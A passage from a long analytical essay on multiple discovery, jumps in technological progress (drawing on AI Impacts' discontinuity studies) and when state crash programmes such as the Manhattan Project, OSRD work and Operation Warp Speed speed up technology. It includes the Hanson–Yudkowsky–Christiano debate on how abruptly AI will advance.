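The probability that nobody makes it is therefore e^−m, and the probability that exactly one person does is m·e^−m. Historians can count only the discoveries that someone made, so the share of those made more than once is:

*(1 − e^−m − m·e^−m) / (1 − e^−m)*

Price pictured 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, which makes *m* equal to 1. On average, nobody grabs 368 of the apples, exactly one person grabs each of another 368, and two or more people grab each of the remaining 264. Those 264 are 42 percent of the 632 apples that anyone grabs.

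| Average number of discoverers (*m*) | Chance that nobody makes the discovery | Share of achieved discoveries made more than once | Average delay without the first discoverer, if the period is ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 100 years |
| 1 | 37% | 42% | 10 years |
| 3 | 5% | 84% | 3.3 years |

A list of multiples is enough to estimate *m*, even though it leaves out discoveries made only once or missed entirely, because in the model the number of discoveries made three times divided by the number made twice is *m*/3. Price and Simonton both found that an *m* of roughly 1 fitted the historical lists. Simonton took this as evidence against strict inevitability, since with an *m* of 1 more than a third of possible discoveries would go unmade in the period.

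By the same formula, Potter's 38 percent corresponds to an *m* of about 0.9, and the 2.9 percent for proteins to about 0.06. These are only rough equivalents, because the model uses the same *m* for every discovery in a group, while Potter explains his high rate by saying that important problems attract more people than others. The model also assumes that people work independently. But rivals stop when they hear that someone has succeeded, so a count of completed duplicates understates how many people would have made the discovery.

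### How long a replacement would take

The table's last column also depends on the assumption that discoveries arrive at a steady rate. If the first discoverer had never lived, the average wait for the second would have been the length of the period divided by *m*. For a ten-year period and an *m* of 3, the average wait is a little over three years.

Clancy made a similar calculation with annual probabilities. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing an idea each year, the chance that nobody else publishes it within 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent. For an important idea with a 10 percent annual chance, that falls to 12 percent.

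In practice, the odds of a discovery change over time. For example, the odds that someone would think of a nuclear chain reaction jumped when news of fission spread in 1939. Without Leo Szilard, the first patent would have come later, but physicists in general would probably still have understood the danger when they did. An average delay is therefore a poor guide to a particular case unless one also knows which other discoveries were on the way.

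Wars and political divisions provide another test, because they separate scientists who would normally read one another's work. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent from its prewar level. Clancy reports that the titles of papers on the two sides grew less alike each year. The separated scientists were drifting towards different subjects instead of making the same discoveries in parallel. Similarly, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis spent 20 years asking American colleagues about a problem, then found in 1990 that Soviet mathematicians had studied such problems extensively.

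Clancy concludes that the main lines of science and technology would survive the loss of any one person, but many of the details would not. He worries most about ideas whose importance nobody sees in advance, since few people are looking for them. Potter is less worried because his list includes such discoveries, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiples is still high. But he did not measure the rate for these discoveries separately, and he describes his evidence on this point as weak.

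### The steam engine

A major technology needs many inventions. The steam engine, for example, developed through many inventions over more than a century. Removing one inventor delays the technology only if the other parts would have been ready without that person's work.

Thomas Newcomen built the first widely used steam engine in 1712 to pump water from a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and outside air pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The engine wasted fuel because the cold water also chilled the cylinder, which the next charge of steam had to heat again.

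Watt noticed this waste while repairing a model of Newcomen's engine at the University of Glasgow. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot. He patented the separate condenser in 1769, and Parliament later extended the patent to 1800. He and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, charged mine owners one third of the value of the coal his engine saved them.

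How much depended on Watt is disputed. Lemley cites a historian who found that others were independently experimenting along similar lines. He also cites work suggesting that Watt's patent may have hastened the high-pressure engine by forcing rivals to look for a design it did not cover. Without Watt, mines would have kept using Newcomen's engine, which other engineers were improving. His absence would have delayed fuel-saving engines, and with them the use of steam where coal was expensive, more than it would have delayed steam power itself.

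Copper and tin mines in Cornwall had to bring their coal in by sea. In 1811, some years after Watt's patent had expired, a group of Cornish mine managers began to publish monthly reports on their pumping engines. Each report gave an engine's "duty", meaning the weight of water it raised by one foot for each bushel of coal, and details of its design. Richard Trevithick and Arthur Woolf introduced engines that used higher-pressure steam, and other engineers copied and adjusted whatever the reports showed to be working. By the 1840s the average duty had roughly tripled without an invention as famous as Watt's condenser.

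The economic historian Alessandro Nuvolari, who studied the Cornish reports, treats them as a case of collective invention. Robert Allen introduced that term in 1983 for a practice he found among ironmasters in north-east England, who openly shared the heights and temperatures of their furnaces and used one another's results to plan new ones. Sharing also made business sense in Cornwall. Many investors owned parts of several mines, so they gained when any of those mines saved coal. The mines did not compete much on price, and an engineer with a high published duty could expect more work.

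### The electronic computer

No single machine marks the beginning of the computer. In Berlin in 1941, Konrad Zuse completed the Z3, a programmable computer built from telephone relays, but an Allied bombing raid destroyed it. At Iowa State College, the physicist John Atanasoff built an electronic machine for solving sets of equations. The college never applied for a patent on it, which Atanasoff attributed to short-term financial considerations. British codebreakers were using an electronic machine called Colossus by early 1944, and their government kept it secret for about 30 years.

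The most famous early computer was ENIAC, which John Mauchly and J. Presper Eckert built for the US Army at the University of Pennsylvania and completed in November 1945. It was electronic, like Atanasoff's machine, but people could set it up for many kinds of calculation. Mauchly and Eckert obtained a patent, and the company that later owned it, Sperry Rand, demanded royalties from other computer makers, including Honeywell, which fought the claim in court. In 1973 a federal judge in Minnesota voided the patent, partly because he found that Mauchly and Eckert had derived its subject matter from Atanasoff. Mauchly had spent several days with Atanasoff in 1941 and had seen his machine.

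The ruling is good evidence against a sole inventor, but it also makes the computer a weaker example of multiple discovery. If Mauchly took important ideas from Atanasoff, then ENIAC and the Iowa machine were not independent inventions. A patent ruling cannot settle how much he took, and ENIAC did far more than Atanasoff's machine could. Zuse and the British codebreakers are better evidence that others would have built computers anyway, since neither knew of the American work.

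Computing then grew as developers shared their ideas. In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote a report on the design of ENIAC's successor, which would keep its program in the same memory as its data. The report circulated widely, and the university held a summer course on computer design in 1946. In 1948 engineers at Manchester ran the first program stored this way. A decade later, within a few months of each other, Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments and Robert Noyce at Fairchild independently invented the integrated circuit, an electrical circuit on a single piece of silicon. Noyce had no doubt that someone else would soon have produced it if Fairchild had not.

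### Invention as recombination

In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist Brian Arthur offers an explanation for why inventors so often make the same invention at about the same time. He argues that every technology combines parts that are themselves technologies, down to the simplest, which use some natural effect. An inventor starts from either a need or a newly found effect and looks for existing parts that can link the two. If a part is missing, the inventor has to devise it, usually from other existing parts. Each successful invention can then become a part of later ones.

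The number of possible inventions grows much faster than the number of parts available to combine. Ten parts make 45 possible pairs, and 20 parts make 190. Most pairs are useless, but once the last part of a useful one is available, anyone who knows the parts and sees the need can put them together. Ogburn and Thomas made the same point about the electric railway, which needed only a railway and an electric motor. Lemley adds that a sudden fall in the price of a part can have the same effect. If batteries became much cheaper, many inventors would make portable versions of plug-in devices.

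Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak tested the idea on a computer. Their program joined simple logic gates at random, kept any circuit that met one of a list of needs, and could then use that circuit as a part in later ones. It eventually produced complicated circuits that could add numbers. When they removed the simpler needs from the list, the complicated circuits did not appear, because the program had not kept the intermediate circuits. Arthur's account therefore explains why a technology cannot arrive much before its parts, but it is less informative about how long people will take to notice a combination once the parts exist.

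### Inventions with no near rival

In the 1930s, a patent attorney named Chester Carlson worked out the method behind the photocopier, which uses static electricity to attract powder and copy a page. The effects he used had been in the scientific literature for years, and he credited the physicist Paul Selenyi's experiments with inspiring him. Large companies were also looking for a way to copy pages, but they were working with photographic chemistry. Lemley, who argues that sole inventors are largely a myth, accepts that nobody else came up with anything similar for decades.

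Most of Lemley's other exceptions are accidents. Charles Goodyear found out how to make rubber durable after someone left a batch on a hot stove, and a glue made at 3M in 1968 lay unused for six years until another employee thought of putting it on bookmarks. Even a second inventor may not show that a discovery would have happened anyway. Thomas Hancock developed a similar rubber process in England, but *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* reports that he apparently began only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it was made.

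Counts of multiple discovery also depend on what the counter accepts as the same invention. Potter counted the transistor as a multiple because Julius Lilienfeld had patented a similar device in 1926, although Lilienfeld probably never built one and could not have made it work with the materials of the time. The drop from 55 to 38 percent in Potter's results comes entirely from excluding people who only described an invention or tried seriously to build it. Ogburn and Thomas listed the steamboat as a multiple with five claimants, but Robert Fulton patented his decades after some of the others, too late to be a good replacement if an earlier inventor had been missing.

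Lemley's cases have the same problem, because he counts both simultaneous invention and gradual improvement by many people as evidence against the sole inventor. The Wright brothers knew the wing shapes, tails and gliders that others had developed. They added a way to control an aircraft by twisting its wings and turning the rudder at the same time, and Lemley names nobody who had independently done that by the time they first flew. His evidence shows that the Wrights had a great deal of help, but not that someone else would have flown in 1903.

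Howells and Katznelson went further in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (IPWatchdog, 2011), where they accused Lemley of getting his facts wrong about Edison, the Wrights, Watt, Fleming and an early car patent. Lemley replied in *Lemley Responds* (2011) that his point was to base patent law on how inventors really work, which is by building on one another's results and racing one another.

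## How often does progress come in a jump?

A discontinuity is a jump in a measure of progress. Its size is the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. If large jumps are common, one project could get far ahead of its rivals, and past trends would give outsiders little warning. If they are rare, a forecaster can do fairly well by extending the past trend. Counts of multiple discovery don't show how common large jumps are, because two teams can make the same large jump in the same year.

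### How AI Impacts measured jumps

The largest search for discontinuities is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) by AI Impacts, a small research group on the future of AI. The group last updated it substantially in 2020. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from friends and readers, from questions on Facebook and Quora, and from people hoping to earn a bounty. They also searched Google Images for graphs with sudden rises.

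They then needed something to measure for each suggestion. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, for example, they could measure how much cotton one worker cleaned in a day or how much it cost to clean a dollar's worth. The choice often depended on what data was available. They left around fifty suggestions unfinished or untouched and ended up with 21 case studies covering 38 trends.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how they turned a jump into years. At each new data point they judged whether earlier progress had been linear or exponential and worked out its average rate. For a linear trend, the size of the jump is:

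*(new value − last value) / earlier progress per year − years since the last value*

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, that rise of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same formula works with the logarithms of the values. Because the formula subtracts the time that actually passed, a century of stagnation followed by a sudden return to the old trend doesn't count as a jump.

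The researchers recorded every jump of at least 10 years and called those of at least 100 years "large". They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a clear break from a well-established trend. Their figures for European book production, for instance, are 50 or 100 years apart, so a point a century ahead of the trend is not very surprising.

Of the 38 trends, 20 contained jumps of 10 years or more. There were 88 such jumps, 39 of them large. They came from 63 events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. Only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust, and 12 of the 38 trends (32 percent) contained at least one such jump. On average, these large, robust jumps made up 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

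### The ten events

| Event | Year | Measure | Jump in years | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Egyptian state |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | Private company |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | Private company |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 | Private company |
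| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | German military |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 | Private team |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 | Port of New York Authority |
| Atomic bomb | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 | US government |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 | Soviet government |
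| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | Basic science |

State programmes produced four of the ten jumps (the pyramid, the gun, the bomb and the missile), and a public authority built the bridge. Four more came from private ventures, although a Royal Navy ship helped lay the 1858 cable and the pilots of 1919 flew a modified bomber to win a newspaper's prize. Only the superconductor came directly from basic science, though the bomb also depended on a recent discovery in physics. Large jumps are therefore not particular to projects organised like the Manhattan Project.

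Some of the ten had little practical effect. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes the *Great Eastern* as about five times the weight of any earlier ship. It seems to have been built mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. The ship never filled its holds and lost money for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger one for four decades. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. The Paris Gun fired small shells and was too inaccurate to hit a chosen target smaller than a city.

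Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases it treated early on. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely, and an effective drug already existed, although it was terrible to take.

In two of the cases, the jump came when steady progress crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster every year after 1903, but their speed didn't affect Atlantic crossings until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then, planes were around four times as fast as the best liners. Ballistic missiles coast for most of their flight, so a missile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the jump of 1957.

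### The atomic bomb's 7,000 years

The strength of an explosive is usually given as the weight of TNT that would do the same job. According to Grace, the best explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 times the strength of TNT in roughly a thousand years, and then in 1945 the atomic bomb reached about 4,500. The rise from 0.5 to 2 is two doublings, or one every 500 years. On an exponential trend, the next step would have taken:

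*500 × log₂(4,500 / 2) ≈ 5,600 years*

On a linear trend, explosives had gained 1.5 units in a thousand years, and the wait would have been far longer:

*(4,500 − 2) / 0.0015 ≈ 3,000,000 years*

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the figure at about 7,000 years. It assumes exponential growth, but it uses specific explosives and their dates instead of round numbers, starting with gunpowder and ending with hexanitrobenzene, the strongest explosive before the bomb. Slightly slower past growth makes a large difference to the result. If strength had risen from 0.5 to only 1.8 between 800 and 1942, the exponential calculation would give almost exactly 7,000 years. The paper also reports results for a linear trend and for an exponential trend without gunpowder, and both are more than 3,000 years. The exact number means little, but the jump is large under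 any reasonable choice of trend.

Physics explains most of the jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) lists the energy stored in various materials. The weakest nuclear source on the list holds about 4,000 times as much energy per kilogram as the best chemical fuel, with nothing in between. Grace also argues that nobody could have started with a weak bomb, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. A reader objected that a badly made bomb can fizzle, and that the United States later built a nuclear weapon equal to only about 10 tons of TNT. But that weapon was small, so it was still very powerful for its weight.

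The minimum amount of material a bomb needs is also less important than it seems. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out that scientists discovered fission less than seven years before the first explosion. If bombs had improved gradually over that period, explosives would still have made about a thousand years' worth of progress each year. The Manhattan Project's budget doesn't explain the size of the jump either. Grace argues that a country that spent a little each year for centuries would still have gone straight from no nuclear weapons to very powerful ones.

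The jump disappears if the measure is cost. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The early atomic bombs cost roughly $16,800 to make for each ton of TNT they equalled, or $111,000 with development included. These estimates are weak because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, and AI Impacts found no long series of prices for comparison. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that the wartime atomic bombs, including their development, cost about as much per person killed as firebombing did, and that by 1950 atomic bombs were about ten times cheaper. The bomb of 1945 was not cheaper on either measure, but it allowed a single aircraft to destroy a city.

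### Chosen cases and chosen measures

AI Impacts searched for trends with jumps, so its 32 percent is at best a loose upper limit on how often technological trends contain a large, robust one, as its researchers acknowledge. They also studied several trends for only part of their history, which introduces some error in the other direction.

The number of jumps found depends strongly on what is measured. Sixteen of the trends tracked a product feature that is desirable but isn't the main reason for making the product, such as the size of a ship. Those trends had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Shipowners want profitable voyages, and Brunel could break the record for size without providing them. The assumed shape of the trend also matters. Warships had been increasing in size at a growing rate before the *Great Eastern*, and on a curve that allows for this, the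 ship's lead over the trend shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13.

Many jumps also mark the start of faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the new material of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. A forecaster who treated that jump as a one-off would have underestimated progress in the following years.

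### Sempere's base rate

In 2020 the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology, which nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each technology and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies.

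Sempere then guessed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which he rounded up to 10. For the technologies with big jumps, he measured the time from the technology's beginning, or from 1750 if it was older, until the jump. The average was 88 years, leaving out printing, which works out to about a 1 percent chance per year. Multiplying 10 percent by 1 percent gives about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a big jump in a technology one knows nothing else about.

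Sempere's list is a fairer sample than AI Impacts' collection, but his judgements are looser. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the technologies on his list. He thought a big jump plausible in seven of them, but AI Impacts' data showed a discontinuity in only three. His list also comes from Wikipedia, so it favours famous technologies, which may be famous partly because they advanced suddenly. For AI, he raised his estimate of the chance of a large, robust jump at some point to 30 percent, but admitted that he had no principled method for the adjustment.

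### The dispute over lumpiness

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since the 1990s about whether progress in AI will be "lumpy", meaning that it will come in a few large advances instead of many small ones. In *Re: Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) answered an argument of Hanson's on a mailing list. Hanson had written that if half a dozen big insights accounted for most progress in AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. But AI programmers needed years of reading and practice, which suggested to him that progress depended on a great many small insights.

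Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question at length on a blog in 2008. Scott Alexander recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with each invention making others possible. Yudkowsky argued mainly from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own methods of thinking and uses the improved version to find further improvements. In a passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, he wrote that this process should either fizzle out quickly or explode, because steady growth would require the returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

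Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but he thinks it will be spread across the world, because research finds that most of innovation's value comes from many small improvements. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also says that progress is unlikely to be lumpy enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning. When Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed earlier Go programs without studying human games, Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

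Hanson also proposed a test using citations. In most fields, citations are spread among papers in nearly the same way once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If AI research is unusually lumpy, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of citations. He later noted that the test might fail because citations might depend on how a paper ranks within its field, in which case their distribution would look the same however large the best advances were.

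Christiano made a different case for continuity in a 2018 essay. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already be changing the world. When many people try to make something more useful, he reasoned, they find the easy improvements quickly, and its usefulness grows smoothly. He made this precise by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since chimpanzees have brains similar to ours but no technology. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas AI developers are trying to make useful systems.

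In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has forerunners but denies that their effects must be proportionate. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it could almost do so but was useless as a source of power. A system with 95 percent of the necessary technology might have far less than 10 percent of the effect. He also expects regulation and institutional delays to keep weaker AI systems from transforming the economy before a much stronger one arrives.

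The historical data partly support Christiano. Jumps were most frequent in product features, which developers often neglect, and AI Impacts found none in the three trends that came closest to measuring overall value. But three trends are a small sample, and these were especially hard to measure. Grace lists as unanswered the question of whether more direct effort makes progress smoother.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding near-term predictions they disagreed on, but they did disagree about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least a 16 percent chance, while Christiano at first gave it less than 4 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. That counts in Yudkowsky's favour, though Christiano's main prediction was about AI having a massive effect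 on the economy, and he had said a gold medal could come well before that.

Base rates can't settle Yudkowsky's argument about recursive self-improvement, because none of the 38 trends, which cover things like ships, bridges and explosives, involves a technology that designs its successors. The atomic bomb isn't a good precedent either, because its jump came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, and AI has no obvious equivalent.

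### From a jump to a lead

Hanson doubts that one project could pull far ahead of the others, and the size of a jump is a poor guide to whether one could. The atomic bomb was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives, yet the Soviet Union tested its own four years later. The 1987 superconductor raised the record temperature for superconductivity to just over 90 degrees above absolute zero, and by 1988 further discoveries had raised it to about 125. AI Impacts measured jumps against each technology's own past progress. It did not measure the imitation lag, which a project's lead depends on.

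A lead must also be usable. Christiano thought that a four-year monopoly on nuclear weapons would have been enough for a decisive advantage, but that a two-year monopoly probably would not. Several readers disagreed because the United States had fewer than 100 bombs as late as 1948, and its slow bombers might not have got past Soviet jet fighters. One added that software is different because its owner can copy it as soon as it works, whereas the United States could not mass-produce atomic bombs until after 1950. A short lead in AI might therefore give a bigger advantage than the same lead in bombs, provided the leader had enough computing power to run the copies.

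## When can a state programme speed a technology up?

A crash programme is a large, urgent, usually state-funded effort to reach one technical goal years sooner. The Manhattan Project tested an atomic bomb less than three years after General Groves took charge, and people who want faster progress on cancer, climate change or pandemics often call for a similar project. Whether extra money would help in these fields depends largely on how much of the remaining work people can do in parallel.

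### Surface area and the runway

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, ask how anyone could tell that artificial general intelligence was one Manhattan Project away. They use the term "surface area" for how far a problem can be divided among many people working at once. A problem with a small surface area may need a series of theoretical breakthroughs, each depending on the last, and only a few people may be able to make them. Hiring thousands more researchers then achieves little. As the theory improves, the surface area grows, and eventually the remaining problems are defined well enough for a crash programme to succeed. Levin and Maas call that stage the runway.

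Their main example is an imaginary atomic programme begun in 1932. They argue that the US government could have spent 0.4, 4 or even 40 percent of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics that year and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Physicists did not yet understand the basic science well enough to give engineers tasks such as separating uranium isotopes or designing the explosive lenses that set off a plutonium bomb. By 1942 they could list those tasks, and spending that peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP was enough.

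Early money might still have sped up some of the science. If a government had paid twenty laboratories to repeat the 1934 experiment in which Fermi's team missed fission, one of them might have found it before the Germans did in 1938. But no official at the time had a reason to pay for that experiment rather than hundreds of others.

For AGI, Levin and Maas describe three scenarios:

- A runway will exist, but researchers have not reached it, because they have yet to discover or understand some essential aspects of intelligence.
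- Researchers are already on the runway. They have the ideas they need, and the rest is a matter of larger models, more data and more compute. A state could then overtake private laboratories by outspending them, and either no state has noticed this or one has started in secret.
- There is no runway. One cheap idea, perhaps from mathematics or neuroscience, suddenly makes existing hardware and software far more capable, so a huge budget would never have been much use.

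In 2020 they thought the first scenario the most likely, partly because no AI laboratory then had even multibillion-dollar annual funding. Some now do. They considered the third unlikely because the closest precedents, including the bomb, the Moon landings and the Human Genome Project, had all needed large-scale engineering. These precedents are weak evidence, since governments set up large projects for problems that seem to need them. Public-key cryptography needed only a few people in Britain and a few in America, so it never had a runway in this sense.

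Levin and Maas also suggest signs that a field is nearing the runway. Researchers would have a list of smaller problems whose solutions add up to the goal, and they would know roughly how much progress a given amount of money or equipment buys. Progress would depend more on things a government can buy than on rare talent. Researchers would also have several ways around each obstacle, and their tests would give quick results. Outsiders could also watch people with inside knowledge, since a laboratory that suddenly seeks and attracts far more money has probably found a use for it.

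### How much time money can save

A simple formula illustrates the argument, though it is not a model of any real project. Suppose that a share *s* of the work has to be done in sequence and that any number of people can divide up the rest. If a government multiplies the effort by *k*, the project takes this fraction of its original time:

*s + (1 − s)/k*

Computer scientists know the same relationship as Amdahl's law, which describes how much faster a program runs on several processors. For a project that would otherwise take ten years, it gives these results:

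| Share of work done in sequence (*s*) | Time with 10 times the effort | Time with 100 times the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.1 years | 9.0 years |
| 0.5 | 5.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 0.1 | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |

Ten times the effort cuts a project to 55 percent of its original time if half the work is sequential, and to 19 percent if only a tenth is. The formula leaves out the difficulty of coordinating more people, so it overstates how much time crash programmes save. It also assumes that someone knows what the work consists of, and in 1932 nobody knew enough about building an atomic bomb to estimate *s*.

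Money can also pay for several attempts at the same step. If five independent methods each have a 30 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. In May 1942, American scientists were studying five methods of making bomb material. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that the scientists in charge proposed building pilot plants for all five before they knew which would work. The calculation does not hold if all the methods depend on the same missing piece of knowledge, because they will then fail together.

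### Penicillin, malaria drugs and radar

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), led by Vannevar Bush, was the American agency for civilian war research. It oversaw dozens of programmes, including the early work on fission before the Army took that over, and spent over $536 million through more than 2,500 contracts. Its programmes are useful to compare because the same officials ran them under the same wartime pressure.

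The US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) supported two routes to penicillin. One was to grow mould and extract the drug from it, as the Oxford team had done. By 1941 this was mainly a production problem, and companies could work on yields, tanks and purification at the same time. American firms made enough each month for roughly 40 patients in 1942 and for about 650,000 by June 1945. The firms made most of the early investment themselves, while government agencies helped them obtain equipment and exchange information without breaking antitrust law.

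The other route was to make penicillin from chemicals, which meant first working out the structure of the molecule. Nine firms, two universities and the Department of Agriculture took part, and some scientists promised results within months. The programme had not succeeded by the time the natural drug was plentiful, and OSRD ended it. It may have slowed production of the natural drug, because companies hesitated to build plants that a chemical process might make worthless.

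The difference between the two routes fits the idea of surface area well. Both groups faced the same urgency, but one was scaling up a working process while the other still had a scientific puzzle to solve. But Gross and Sampat also mention other obstacles, including a shortage of penicillin for experiments and too little exchange between British and American teams. The failed work later helped chemists develop partly synthetic penicillins in the 1950s.

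Malaria research shows that a problem can be easy to divide and still take too long to solve. Firms and universities across the country tested more than 14,000 compounds on animals and 80 on people. The search produced chloroquine, which became a major treatment but came too late for the war. Allied soldiers instead took atabrine, a German drug on sale before the war, after American researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective.

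Radar developed quickly even though OSRD kept most of the work in one place. Physicists already understood the basic science, and in 1940 a British mission brought the United States the cavity magnetron, which generates powerful microwaves. The Radiation Laboratory at MIT began work that November with about 20 scientists. By January they were testing radar sets on the university's roofs, and the staff eventually grew to nearly 4,000. OSRD's contracts with MIT totalled $106.8 million, 94 percent of it for radar, and by 1945 the armed forces had bought over $3 billion worth of radar equipment.

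OSRD considered splitting the microwave work among several universities but decided that this would make the laboratory less efficient. The engineers improved radar mainly by building a set, trying it out and building a better one. Their progress depended heavily on fast feedback, which shortens the sequential steps. The formula leaves this out because it treats the time those steps take as fixed.

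### Crash programmes after the war

Later programmes differed greatly in size, and several were too small to count as new Manhattan Projects. The costs below are approximate, and are in the prices of the time unless the table gives another year.

| Programme | Years | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 1961–1972 | $25 billion | First Moon landing in July 1969 |
| War on cancer | From 1971 | $1.6 billion authorised for the first three years | No general cure; US cancer death rate rose until 1991 |
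| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | $400 million | Working parallel computers with little commercial use |
| Strategic Computing (US) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Advances in computing, but no general machine intelligence |
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | $2.7 billion in 1991 prices | Essentially complete sequence two years early |
| Operation Warp Speed | 2020–2021 | $18 billion by late 2020 | First vaccines authorised in December 2020 |

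When President John F. Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in May 1961, the United States had put one man in space, for about 15 minutes. But engineers understood the physics of the journey well and were already developing a suitable large rocket engine. NASA could assign the rocket, the guidance computer and the landing craft to different contractors. Apollo reached its goal in a little over eight years, but the last landing came less than four years after the first. A government can evidently pay for an achievement without creating a technology that others go on using.

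The work of reading the human genome was easy to divide, because laboratories could read different stretches of DNA and join the results. In 1998 a private company, Celera, said it would finish in three years for about $300 million. It planned to break the whole genome into fragments, read them with new automated machines and reassemble them by computer. This competition sped up the state programme, which brought its own draft forward, and the two groups announced their drafts together in June 2000. Celera's figure understates the cost of the work, because the company also used data that the state programme had published.

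Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, began in May 2020 and took the Manhattan Project as an explicit model. Gross and Sampat describe how it supported several vaccines at once and paid for production before trials had shown which ones worked. It also started with a good deal of knowledge, since researchers had worked for years on messenger RNA vaccines and related coronaviruses. They designed the first candidates within days of seeing the new virus's genetic sequence.

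Pfizer and BioNTech made the first Covid-19 vaccine that American regulators authorised. Pfizer took no development money from Operation Warp Speed but had an advance order worth $1.95 billion, so the programme was not solely responsible for the speed. Warp Speed could run factories and trials at the same time, but researchers still had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease before they could tell whether a vaccine protected people. Gross and Sampat argue that the government should also have coordinated research on treatments, tests and hospital practice, as the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development might have done.

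### Cancer and machine intelligence

In 1971 President Richard Nixon asked for an effort against cancer like those that had split the atom and taken men to the Moon, and some supporters hoped for a cure by 1976. But biologists did not yet know how a healthy cell becomes cancerous, and many suspected viruses. Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues did not report until 1976 that a cancer gene carried by a chicken virus had come from normal cells. Cancer is also many diseases, so a treatment for one often does little for another. The money funded valuable research, but it could not guarantee a cure by a set date. The American death rate from cancer fell by about a third in the three decades after 1991, partly because smoking declined.

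Japan's Fifth Generation project tried to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. Its engineers chose logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from facts and rules, and built special machines with many processors to run it. The machines worked, but ordinary commercial computers improved so quickly that there was little reason to buy the special ones.

The Japanese project helped to prompt an American one, the Strategic Computing Initiative. An online entry from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, compares Washington's reaction with the alarm over the Sputnik satellite in 1957. The defence research agency DARPA paid for work on chips, computer designs and AI software, and for three military applications: a robotic vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and battle-management software for the Navy. According to War on the Rocks,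 the programme was a deliberate attempt to advance a whole research front instead of a single technology.

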